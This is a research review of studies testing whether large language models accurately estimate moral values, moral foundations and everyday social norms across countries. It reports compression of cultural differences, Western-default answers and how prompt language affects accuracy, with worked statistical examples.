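*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* reaches a pessimistic conclusion for different reasons. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, including GPT-2 and OPT-125M. A first version of the paper, *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024), reached the same conclusion. They also measured how much each topic divides countries. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' scores, which makes the models' standard deviation roughly 0.2 to 0.5 times the survey's. This is weak evidence that the models compress differences between countries, because the phrase method has no natural unit and the spread depends partly on how the researchers rescaled the scores.

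Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues then checked whether the models' scores vary more between countries on the topics where survey answers do too. For GPT-2 Medium the correlation was −0.20, whereas Ramezani and Xu had found 0.73 for the same model and survey. The wording of the prompt probably accounts for the difference. Ramezani and Xu got 0.73 with sentences beginning "In [country]" but −0.36 with "People in [country] believe", and Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues averaged the scores from the two wordings. Because there are only 19 topics and the correlation changes sign with the wording, neither −0.20 nor 0.73 is good evidence of what GPT-2 had learned about these disagreements.

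### Newer models and broader values

More recent work with the World Values Survey mostly covers broader values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each answer to ten of the survey's questions. The questions cover topics such as national pride, how justifiable certain acts are, and what children should learn at home. The researchers used the estimates to place each country on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to a concern with tolerance and self-expression.

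The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, which suggests that current models contain a good deal of information about how national values differ. They were less accurate about change over time. The positions they gave tended to be several years out of date, and when Daryani and colleagues named a year, the models reproduced only part of the movement between surveys. They also rarely reproduced reversals, in which a country moves one way and then back. A user who asks how a country's attitudes have shifted since 2000 may therefore get an answer that understates the change.

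*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports less favourable results for models' positions on the same map. Models that answered as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved their answers towards that country, but consistently not far enough. This shortfall compresses the differences between countries, which matches the pattern in GPT-3's errors on abortion and divorce.

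A model can also match every average and still misrepresent how people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across human respondents and once across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between any two national populations was 0.64 to 0.95. The distance for the Mistral model that came closest to the American averages was 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated. Correlations based on country averages could not have detected this problem, although the four models tested were small and are now old.

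A model's own moral judgments may cause some of its errors about other countries' norms. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, compared how 12 models represent right and wrong internally with their mistakes about norms in 75 countries. The mistakes were related to how the models represented each culture's norms relative to their own ethics. The conflict between a model's ethics and its inferences about other cultures tended to be worse in models trained to follow instructions, and it limited the models most for non-Western and low-income regions. If this is right, more facts about those regions might not be enough to correct the estimates, because the training that shapes a model's own moral views could still distort its estimates of other people's views.

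## Estimates of moral foundations in 48 countries

People in two countries can condemn divorce for different reasons, mainly a concern for purity in one and respect for parents in the other. Survey questions about single acts can't separate these reasons, but a questionnaire about moral foundations, such as the MFQ-2, can. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of six foundation scores in 48 countries with the answers of 90,802 people. The models did poorly, overstating how concerned people are with morality in several Western countries and understating it in many other countries. The four researchers, who include two developers of the MFQ-2, Mohammad Atari and Jesse Graham, call this stereotyping.

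### The survey and the prompt

Participants answered the MFQ-2, which gives six scores, each from 1 to 5. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers collected the main dataset online and weighted it to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

Weighting respondents by age can change a country's average because moral foundation scores vary with age. In the American sample of *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, older people scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity and lower on equality. If 80% of a country's respondents are under 40 and average 3.0 on purity, while the rest average 3.5, the raw average is 3.1. But if half the country's adults are 40 or older, each older respondent should count for 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people and each younger one for 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which raises the average to 3.25.

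The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other OpenAI models how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. This total is consistent with six versions of GPT, since 36 statements, 48 countries and ten repetitions make 17,280 answers per model.

The model is asked to estimate how "the average person" would answer, not to give its own judgment, but the phrase is slightly ambiguous because it could mean the average answer or the most common one. One statement on the MFQ-2 expresses admiration for people who remain virgins until marriage. If 60% of people in a country answer 5 and 40% answer 1, the national average is 3.4. A model could reasonably answer 5, since most people there would, and the comparison would count this as an error of 1.6 points.

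### Measuring the distance

To compare a model with a whole country, the researchers treated the six scores as a point in six-dimensional space and measured the Euclidean distance between the model's point and the survey's:

d = √Σ(m_f − h_f)²,

where m_f is the model's estimate for foundation f and h_f is the survey average. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Foundation | Survey | Model | Difference | Squared |
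| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Equality | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Proportionality | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Loyalty | 3.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Authority | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Purity | 3.7 | 3.1 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 0.67, so the distance is √0.67, or about 0.82. A perfect estimate has a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is √(6 × 4²), or about 9.8.

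Squaring gives large errors more weight, so equality and purity account for over 90% of the total here. It also removes the signs, so the distance can't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates a country's moral concern. A model that was 0.6 too high on purity would get the same distance as this one. The average of the signed differences, which is −0.15 in this example, shows the overall direction.

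The distance also doesn't distinguish errors in the overall level of the ratings from errors in how the foundations compare with each other. A model that rated all six foundations 0.33 points too low would have nearly the same distance, even though it got the differences between them right.

### Which values and which countries

Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones. They overestimated overall moral concern in countries including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. UMass Amherst (2026), where two of the researchers work, describes a map showing that GPT-4o estimated overall moral concern more accurately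 in Western nations.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a broad pattern. The survey has an average of about 1,900 respondents per country, so even if individual scores had a standard deviation of a full point, the standard error of a country's mean would be only 1/√1,900, or about 0.02.

The errors could affect practical advice. A counsellor who asks a chatbot about clients from Morocco may get an answer that understates how much purity matters to them, and so may not expect a client to see a question about sex or diet as a moral one.

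### The checks

The language of the questionnaire could have affected the answers and made the main comparison unfair to the models, so the researchers recruited another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries. They gave these people questionnaires translated into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

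They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. Atari told Dolan that different AI systems can reproduce the same kinds of distortion, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to OpenAI's models.

For the last check, the researchers replaced moral foundations theory with Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as seven ways in which people cooperate, including helping family, returning favours and being brave. They used a dataset that covers 63 countries and 29 languages, and again found large errors for non-Western countries. The result therefore probably does not depend on how the MFQ-2 divides up morality.

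However, none of these checks corrects for differences in how readily people agree with statements, a problem common to most questionnaires. The MFQ-2 is especially vulnerable because it has no reverse-scored items. Someone who tends to choose 4 or 5 whatever the statement will score high on all six foundations. If this habit is more common in Nigeria than in Canada, it accounts for part of Nigeria's higher "moral concern" score. A model asked to predict the answers should in principle account for the habit, but failing to do so is different from underestimating how much Nigerians care about right and wrong.

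Online respondents may also be better educated and more globally connected than other people in their country, and weighting by age and sex doesn't correct this. This bias could make the models look more accurate than they are. For example, if Moroccans who are rarely online put more weight on purity than those who answer internet surveys, the true national average is higher than the survey's, and the models' underestimate is larger than it appears.

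### Stereotypes or missing information?

Psychologists measure a moral stereotype by comparing what people believe about a group with the group's own answers. Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020), in *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, had 300 Pakistani men and women fill in the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire for themselves, then again as a typical member of the other gender would. Zewail and colleagues had language models do the guessing instead of people.

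The researchers expected valence inaccuracy in particular, in which people overestimate the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimate those of other groups. A model has no group of its own, but most of its training text comes from Western societies. The researchers suggest that when a model has little information about a culture, it relies on patterns from the text it has most of, much as people with limited experience of a group overgeneralise about it.

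On this account, missing information helps cause the stereotype. But a model that has no information about Nigeria and gives it a middling score differs from one that has learned the false stereotype that Nigerians are less moral. Accurate data might be enough to correct the first model, but it would have to overcome the stereotype in the second.

The direction of the errors can't tell these apart. Suppose a model's estimate for a country follows

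m = M + k(h − H),

where h is the country's survey score, H is the survey average over all countries, M is the model's average, and k measures how closely the estimates follow real differences. The error is then

m − h = (M − H) − (1 − k)(h − H).

When k is below 1, the second part lowers estimates for high-scoring countries and raises them for low-scoring ones. If non-Western countries score higher in the survey, a model will tend to underestimate them relative to Western countries, even if it has no bias specific to either group. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) note in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* that people outside WEIRD societies endorsed purity more in the original MFQ-2 research.

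With two invented countries, the possibilities look like this:

| Purity score | Western country | Non-Western country | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | 2.6 | 4.0 | – |
| Model with no information (k = 0) | 3.2 | 3.2 | +0.6 and −0.8 |
| Model with the order reversed (k below 0) | 3.6 | 3.0 | +1.0 and −1.0 |
| Model that exaggerates (k above 1) | 2.2 | 4.4 | −0.4 and +0.4 |

The first two models make errors in the same direction, but only the second treats Westerners as more concerned with purity. The third exaggerates a real difference, which many people would call stereotyping. People's beliefs about political groups can do the same, as the full title of *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* indicates with the phrase "exaggeration of differences". Most of the reported errors for GPT are in the opposite direction.

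Researchers can find k by fitting a line through the models' estimates and the survey averages for each foundation. The line's slope equals the between-society correlation multiplied by the compression. A slope near zero would mean that the models' estimates hardly change with real differences, while a clearly negative slope would be good evidence of a false belief about who is more moral. The Euclidean distance can be large in either case.

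Some of the other findings are also consistent with missing information. Atari told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. People there can publish more openly about their lives and opinions, which would give models more to learn from. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich and Western, so this doesn't settle whether missing information is the cause. Prompting in local languages didn't fix the problem, but that result is equally ambiguous, since a model may have seen little Urdu text about morality too.

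The overestimates for Western countries are harder to explain if models apply Western values to everyone, because that would produce accurate scores for Canada and wrong ones for Nigeria. A default answer between the two countries' actual scores would produce errors in both, in the directions the researchers found. Another possibility is that training on human feedback, which Atari also mentions as a likely source of bias, makes models too ready to describe people as caring.

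### A similar test on open models

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent rerun, and it gives more direct evidence for default answers. Münker gave the MFQ-2 to six open models from Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen). The prompt contained only the task and a persona from one of 19 populations, and each model answered 50 times per persona. Münker then compared the results with the human data from the questionnaire's original study.

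Human answers varied substantially between countries on loyalty, authority and purity, while the answers from Llama 3.1 8B varied much less. Those from Mistral 7B varied more than Llama's but were off in the same direction for every country. These are some of the differences between the models and people:

| Population | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 0.62 | 4.79 | 1.42 |
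| Saudi Arabia | 0.95 | 4.68 | 0.91 |
| New Zealand | 2.28 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| Japan | 3.84 | 1.71 | 1.92 |

Münker calls the figures mean absolute differences, but some exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. They are therefore useful only for comparing one entry with another.

Llama's estimates were closest to human responses in Egypt and furthest from those in Japan, and Mistral's were the reverse. This pattern makes more sense if each model has a usual level of agreement that changes too little from country to country, which would bring its estimates closer to populations that agree about as strongly as it usually does. If both models had simply learned more about the West, their estimates should have been least accurate for the same countries.

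The full results don't support Münker's conclusion that the models represent Western cultures better. Averaged over all six models, the difference was smaller for the five African countries (1.42) than for the five European ones (1.57). Without Mistral 7B, by far the least accurate model, the gap between the two groups widens, with averages of 0.90 and 1.17. Japan had the largest average difference of any country, at 2.97. The African results conflict with the large distances that Zewail and colleagues found in sub-Saharan Africa, though the models, prompts and samples of people all differ.

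Münker also tested whether changing the country changed the answers to each statement by more than chance. It did for only two of the 36 statements with Mistral 7B, but for 34 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 32 with the larger Mistral model. Most of these models therefore respond to the name of a country. However, when a model gives almost identical answers every time, a difference between countries can be statistically significant even if it is far too small or in the wrong direction.

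Bigger models didn't reliably match people better. Mistral's large model was much closer to people than its small one (1.04 versus 3.49), but Qwen's large model was further away than its small one (1.14 versus 0.82).

### Newer models and pictures of people

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Münker's models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026, so we can infer little from the size of their errors about what a current chatbot would answer. There is some reason to expect improvement, since Daryani and colleagues found that newer models placed most countries close to their surveyed positions on a map of broader values. That map has only two dimensions, though, and neither is a moral foundation.

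Howard and colleagues tested some newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B, on a different task. They showed pictures of the same person in different settings, such as a church, a mosque or a Shinto shrine, to six open models that can read images, and asked what moral, ethical and political values the person held. Because the person stayed the same, any consistent change in the answers had to come from the setting. Other sets of images varied the person's apparent nationality or wealth.

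Howard and colleagues then sorted the values into moral foundations and checked whether the changes matched those in two surveys, the MFQ-2 data and the World Values Survey. The second survey wasn't designed around moral foundations, so they used three language models to assign its questions to foundations. The national scores agreed well with the MFQ-2 only for loyalty, authority and purity, and they dropped the rest. This was sensible, because a badly sorted question could otherwise have looked like a mistake by the model being tested.

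Several models reversed the survey's relationship between socioeconomic status and respect for authority. Two other recurring errors depended on race and affected people who looked Middle Eastern. These findings are better evidence of stereotyping than a large distance is. A model without information about rich and poor people would attribute the same respect for authority to both, but these models put them in the wrong order. If a model errs about a person in a given setting only when the person looks Middle Eastern, ignorance of the setting can't explain the error.

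A weakness of this design is that a photograph is not a good basis for judging what someone values. One newer model, Gemma-4-31B, refused to answer over 90% of the time, and the models that did answer may have produced stereotypes partly because they were asked to. By contrast, the questions in the GPT study were about national averages, which have correct answers.

### Models' own foundation scores

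A model's estimates for other people may not resemble its own moral profile. Kirgis measured the profiles of 21 models by asking them, without naming a country, to rate the 116 short scenarios written by Scott Clifford and colleagues. Kirgis reports the average difference between the ratings of each company's models and those of a nationally representative American sample for each foundation.

The models ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order as people did, but they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. For instance, an employee who covers up a colleague's mistake is loyal but dishonest.

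| Foundation | Models' own judgments, compared with Americans' | GPT's estimates, compared with national surveys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | More severe | Too high in Western countries |
| Fairness | More severe | Equality too low in most countries |
| Authority | Less severe | Too high in Western countries |
| Purity | Less severe | Too low in most countries |

The results for care and purity fit the idea that models attribute their own values to other people, but the results for authority don't, because the models judged disobedience leniently themselves but overestimated Westerners' respect for authority. Fairness is hard to compare because its scenarios include copying a classmate's exam answers, while the equality statements mostly concern equal incomes. The two studies also used different kinds of question. Someone can strongly agree that children should obey their parents and still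 think it a minor offence for a girl to take the car after curfew.

Kirgis found that each company's larger and more capable models were generally further from the American average, placing less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. Greater capability could therefore move a model's own judgments away from the public's while improving its estimates of public opinion. If a model's own judgments distort its estimates, as Ramezani and Xu's work on 12 models suggests, the shift in judgments would counteract the improvement in estimates.

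Findings about models' own profiles also differ between studies. *AI Psychometrics* reports the opposite result for earlier models, which put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Those models answered the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general principles, while Kirgis used concrete scenarios. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, since models answered the two tests inconsistently in a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that Kirgis cites. The language of the questionnaire can also change the profile, and *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) cautions against treating such scores as direct evidence of a model's internal moral orientation.

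## Everyday norms in 90 societies

Surveys about divorce or moral foundations leave out most everyday rules, such as whether it's all right to sing on a bus. Strimling and colleagues found that models estimate such rules very accurately for Americans. When three of the same researchers extended the test to 90 societies, four leading models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half and were often wrong about which societies were stricter.

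### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey behind this test, the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations, for a total of 150 scenarios. The behaviours were arguing, laughing out loud, swearing, kissing on the mouth, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. The situations were a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party.

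Participants rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). A society's score for a scenario is the average of its participants' ratings, typically about 54 of them. The Saudi survey left out kissing, and the Kuwaiti survey left out kissing and flirting, to satisfy local ethics reviewers.

Norms varied much more between scenarios than between societies. In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account for general readers, the researchers write that this surprised them, because people usually discuss norms in terms of cultural differences. Someone who moves abroad will usually find that the same ordinary behaviours are acceptable there as at home.

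The researchers also asked what someone who disapproves of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. The possible answers included that it is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. People in very different societies gave similar answers. They chose "vulgar" for kissing in a job interview, "inconsiderate" for laughing out loud in a library, and "senseless" for reading a newspaper at the movies.

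Societies differ more in how much weight they give each of these concerns. Eriksson and colleagues measured this with nine dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. A society scores high on what they call individualistic morality if its people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. High-scoring societies had more permissive norms overall, with a larger difference for vulgar behaviour and a smaller one for inconsiderate behaviour.

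No single ranking of societies from strict to lenient fits every behaviour. For example, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park. A model that had learned only that Sweden is permissive and Ethiopia is strict would therefore be wrong about which society is stricter for some behaviours.

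The differences are still fairly systematic. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) predicts norms from how much concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. The model accounts for 88% of the variance in the everyday norms. That figure seems to cover all combinations of scenario and society together, so much of it probably comes from differences between scenarios, as with a pooled correlation. But if the theory is even roughly right, a language model that has read nothing about singing on buses in Zambia could still make a decent guess at how acceptable it is there, based on what the model has learned about Zambians' broader values.

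### What four models estimated

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson et al., 2026) gave the same scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt was much like the one in the American study, except that each model had to estimate the average rating in each of the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression | Between-society correlation | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Average error, in points |
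| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Within any one society, the models were good at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at predicting how societies differed. For every model, the spread of estimates across societies was less than half the spread in the survey. The between-society correlation, calculated separately for each scenario, averaged 0.23 to 0.33. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 points (Claude) to 0.64 points (GPT-5.4).

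Multiplying the correlation by the compression gives the share of a real difference between societies that appears in the estimates. For a scenario with GPT-5's average figures, that share is 0.27 × 0.49, or 0.13. If people in one society rate singing on a bus one point higher than people in another, GPT-5's estimates would differ by only about 0.13 points on average. This is a typical scenario, and the models did better on the scenarios that divide societies most.

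Random error in the survey explains little of this. Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents in half and checked how well the halves agreed. They concluded that even perfect estimates would correlate with the survey at about 0.90. After they corrected for noise in both the survey and the models' answers, the correlations rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting the survey's spread for noise raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54.

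GPT-5 came closer to the average American rating than 97.8% of Americans did, even with its answers rounded to whole numbers. But in the 90-society test, it came closer to a society's average than only 55% of that society's respondents did, with a range of 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this measure, at 82%. The two surveys used different scenarios and scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

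All four models are now weaker than the best available. Eriksson and colleagues used some newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, to review drafts of the paper but didn't test them, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the study. Newer models won't necessarily do better. GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5 and scored slightly worse on every measure in the table, though only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

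### Kissing, talking and newspapers

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. These are some of GPT-5's results, each averaged over the ten situations:

| Behaviour | Between-society correlation | Share of concerns that were about vulgarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
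| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

GPT-5 predicted fairly well where people accept kissing in public, but could hardly predict where they accept talking. The other models had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

Eriksson and colleagues noticed in GPT-5's results that accuracy was higher for behaviour people consider vulgar. A pattern found by looking through data can easily be a coincidence, so they tested it on the other three models. In April 2026, before putting any questions to those models, they publicly registered two predictions: that compression would be below 1, and that accuracy would rise with vulgarity. They also had to rule out a duller explanation, which is that vulgar behaviour might simply divide societies more and so give a model more to get right. Their regression was

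accuracy = a + b × vulgarity + c × spread,

where accuracy is a scenario's between-society correlation, vulgarity is the share of concerns that were about vulgarity, and spread is how much societies differ on the scenario in the survey.

Both predictions held for all three models. Among scenarios that divided societies equally, the correlation was about 0.07 higher when the vulgarity share was 10 percentage points higher. Of the other two concerns, inconsiderateness had almost no relationship with accuracy, and lacking sense had a slightly negative one.

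One possible reason is that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. A travel guide may warn visitors about kissing in the street, but few guides discuss how people feel about reading a newspaper in a restaurant. The survey researchers also link vulgarity to purity, and models may have learned more about where purity matters. GPT models did underestimate purity in most countries, but a model can underestimate it everywhere and still rank countries in roughly the right order.

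The link between accuracy and vulgarity depends heavily on kissing, flirting and swearing. Each has a vulgarity share of at least 46%, while no other behaviour exceeds 20%. Among the other twelve behaviours, GPT-5's accuracy correlates with vulgarity at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues still found the link when they repeated the GPT-5 analysis leaving out one behaviour at a time, but at least two of these three were always in the data. Models may be good at judging vulgar behaviour in general, or only at judging romance and swearing. To find out which, researchers would need to test other behaviour that people find vulgar, such as spitting or burping.

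### Why models seem to do better in richer societies

Models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues first removed each society's overall difference in strictness from the errors, then compared them with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation ranged from −0.52 for GPT-5.4 to −0.77 for Gemini. Most of this pattern, which resembles the Western bias other researchers have reported, seems to come from two features of the survey answers.

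One is that more developed societies tended to have less unusual norms, which are easier to guess. The other is how widely people spread their ratings across the scenarios. Suppose that respondents in two societies put three scenarios in the same order, but with different strength (these figures are invented):

| | Talking at a party | Eating on a bus | Shouting at a funeral | Model's average error |
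| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's estimate for both | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | – |
| Society A | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| Society B | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.80 |

The model has the same information about both societies, but its error is more than twice as large for society B. Something similar happened in the study, where all four models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, by a factor of 1.33 to 1.58. Their estimates were therefore closer to people's ratings in societies where those ratings were widely spread, which were usually the more developed ones.

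When Eriksson and colleagues included development, unusual norms and spread in one regression, the standardised coefficient for development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15. The coefficient for spread was between −0.59 and −0.75. Spread and development are closely correlated (0.71), so the regression can't fully separate them.

It's also unclear why ratings were less spread out in poorer societies. People there may hold milder views about these scenarios, or avoid the ends of the scale. More of them may have answered carelessly, and random answers pull every average towards the middle. The survey's attention check told people to tick two particular boxes, and the share who passed varied widely between societies. If carelessness was more common in poorer societies, the models' larger errors there partly reflect worse survey data.

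Another result is evidence that the models aren't simply better at Western norms. Eriksson and colleagues measured how much of a society's departures from the worldwide average appeared in the models' estimates. Depending on the model, the share was 18% to 29% in Western societies and 26% to 44% in Asian societies, where all four models did best. Even if the models were trained on more text about the West, they don't seem to have learned much from it about how Western societies differ from the rest of the world in these everyday norms.

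### Changing the language, the scale and the population

The survey used 41 translated questionnaires, but the main prompts to the models were in English. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios:

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Between-society correlation, English | Between-society correlation, local language |
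| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using local languages helped a little. Claude's estimates then varied twice as much between societies, but the correlation hardly improved, so most of the added variation was inaccurate.

Some of it may come from the languages themselves. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Claude's compression for these four societies was 0.41 in English but 0.74 when all the questions were in Turkish. If the language changes how a model uses the scale, asking about each society in a different language will create differences unrelated to norms. Asking about each of the four in its own language did not bring the estimates closer to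 the surveyed differences for GPT-5 or Claude. It did for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but neither improvement was larger than its standard error.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison. Respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain any differences between them in the survey or in the models' answers. None of the models reproduced these differences. For each point by which Algerians and Saudis differed, the models' estimates differed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English, and by between −0.19 and 0.06 points in Arabic.

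Other changes to the prompt made little difference. On 30 scenarios, the researchers tried a scale from 0 to 100 and also asked directly how appropriate the behaviour is in the named society, without mentioning imaginary respondents. Compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55. The main prompt was missing a space, which produced phrases like "ofargue at a party", but correcting this on a subset of the data changed little.

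Most of the survey's respondents were students, while the prompt asked about people in general, and this mismatch was a more serious worry. In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, its between-society correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

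The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from a survey that Michele Gelfand and colleagues conducted between 2000 and 2003, so the researchers could compare ratings 20 years apart. Norms had changed little, but the changes were similar across societies. Crying and listening to music on headphones had become more acceptable, and flirting and arguing less so. For each scenario, the models estimated current ratings and those of 20 years earlier. They got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of the scenarios, while always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right for 56%. Only Gemini did better than that. GPT-5's estimated changes had a correlation of 0.24 with the real ones, but this fell to −0.08 without the headphones scenarios.

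### When the prompt names no society

People who ask a chatbot whether something is rude often don't say where they live. To find out what answers they get, Eriksson and colleagues had each model rate the 150 scenarios with no society named, then compared these default ratings with the model's estimates for each of the 90 societies.

The default ratings from GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches. The models' estimates for the United States weren't especially typical, so that doesn't explain the match. When the researchers ranked the 90 sets of estimates by how close each was to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

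However, the default ratings were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. When societies were ranked by how close their surveyed norms were to a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The defaults were therefore closer to the models' ratings for the United States than to Americans' own ratings. A user in Lagos who doesn't mention Nigeria will probably get much the same answer as one who asks about the United States.

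Naming the country changes the answer only a little. The default ratings were 0.11 to 0.20 points from the closest society's estimates and 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average estimates for all 90 societies.

### Missing knowledge, poor prompts or poor calibration

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the models may lack information about particular societies, the prompts may fail to bring out what the models have learned, or the models may be bad at turning that knowledge into numbers. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the researchers say they can't separate them with their data, although some of the evidence offers clues.

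Poor calibration is the least convincing main explanation. The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so they did not avoid large numerical differences in general. If they had only understated the differences between societies, the between-society correlation would still be high.

Stretching the estimates would actually make them worse. Suppose a model gets a scenario's overall average right. Let r be its between-society correlation and c its compression. Its squared error, relative to that of giving every society the same average rating, is

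1 + c² − 2rc.

The relative squared error is lowest when c equals r. With GPT-5's average figures, it is 1 + 0.24 − 0.26, or about 0.98, so GPT-5's distinctions between societies reduce the squared error by only about 2%. Stretching the estimates until c was 1 would raise it to 1.46, because that would magnify the wrong differences along with the right ones. When the correlation is this low, estimates should vary little between societies, and GPT-5's already varied more than the ideal. The low correlation is therefore a more serious failure than the compression.

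On other tasks, calibration can be the main problem. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's simulated averages for the 27 EU countries correlated with the real ones at 0.63 and 0.65 on two survey outcomes, but its overall average was too low on at least one of them. A simple correction to the overall level would help there, but not with everyday norms.

The details in a prompt can greatly affect how well a model's answers match people's. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as if they were individual respondents in 30 countries. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt gave only a respondent's gender, age and birth year. Adding the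 country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding more personal details brought no consistent gain. The model also ranked countries backwards on some questions when the prompt gave the answer scale only as numbers, but not when it described the ends of the scale in words.

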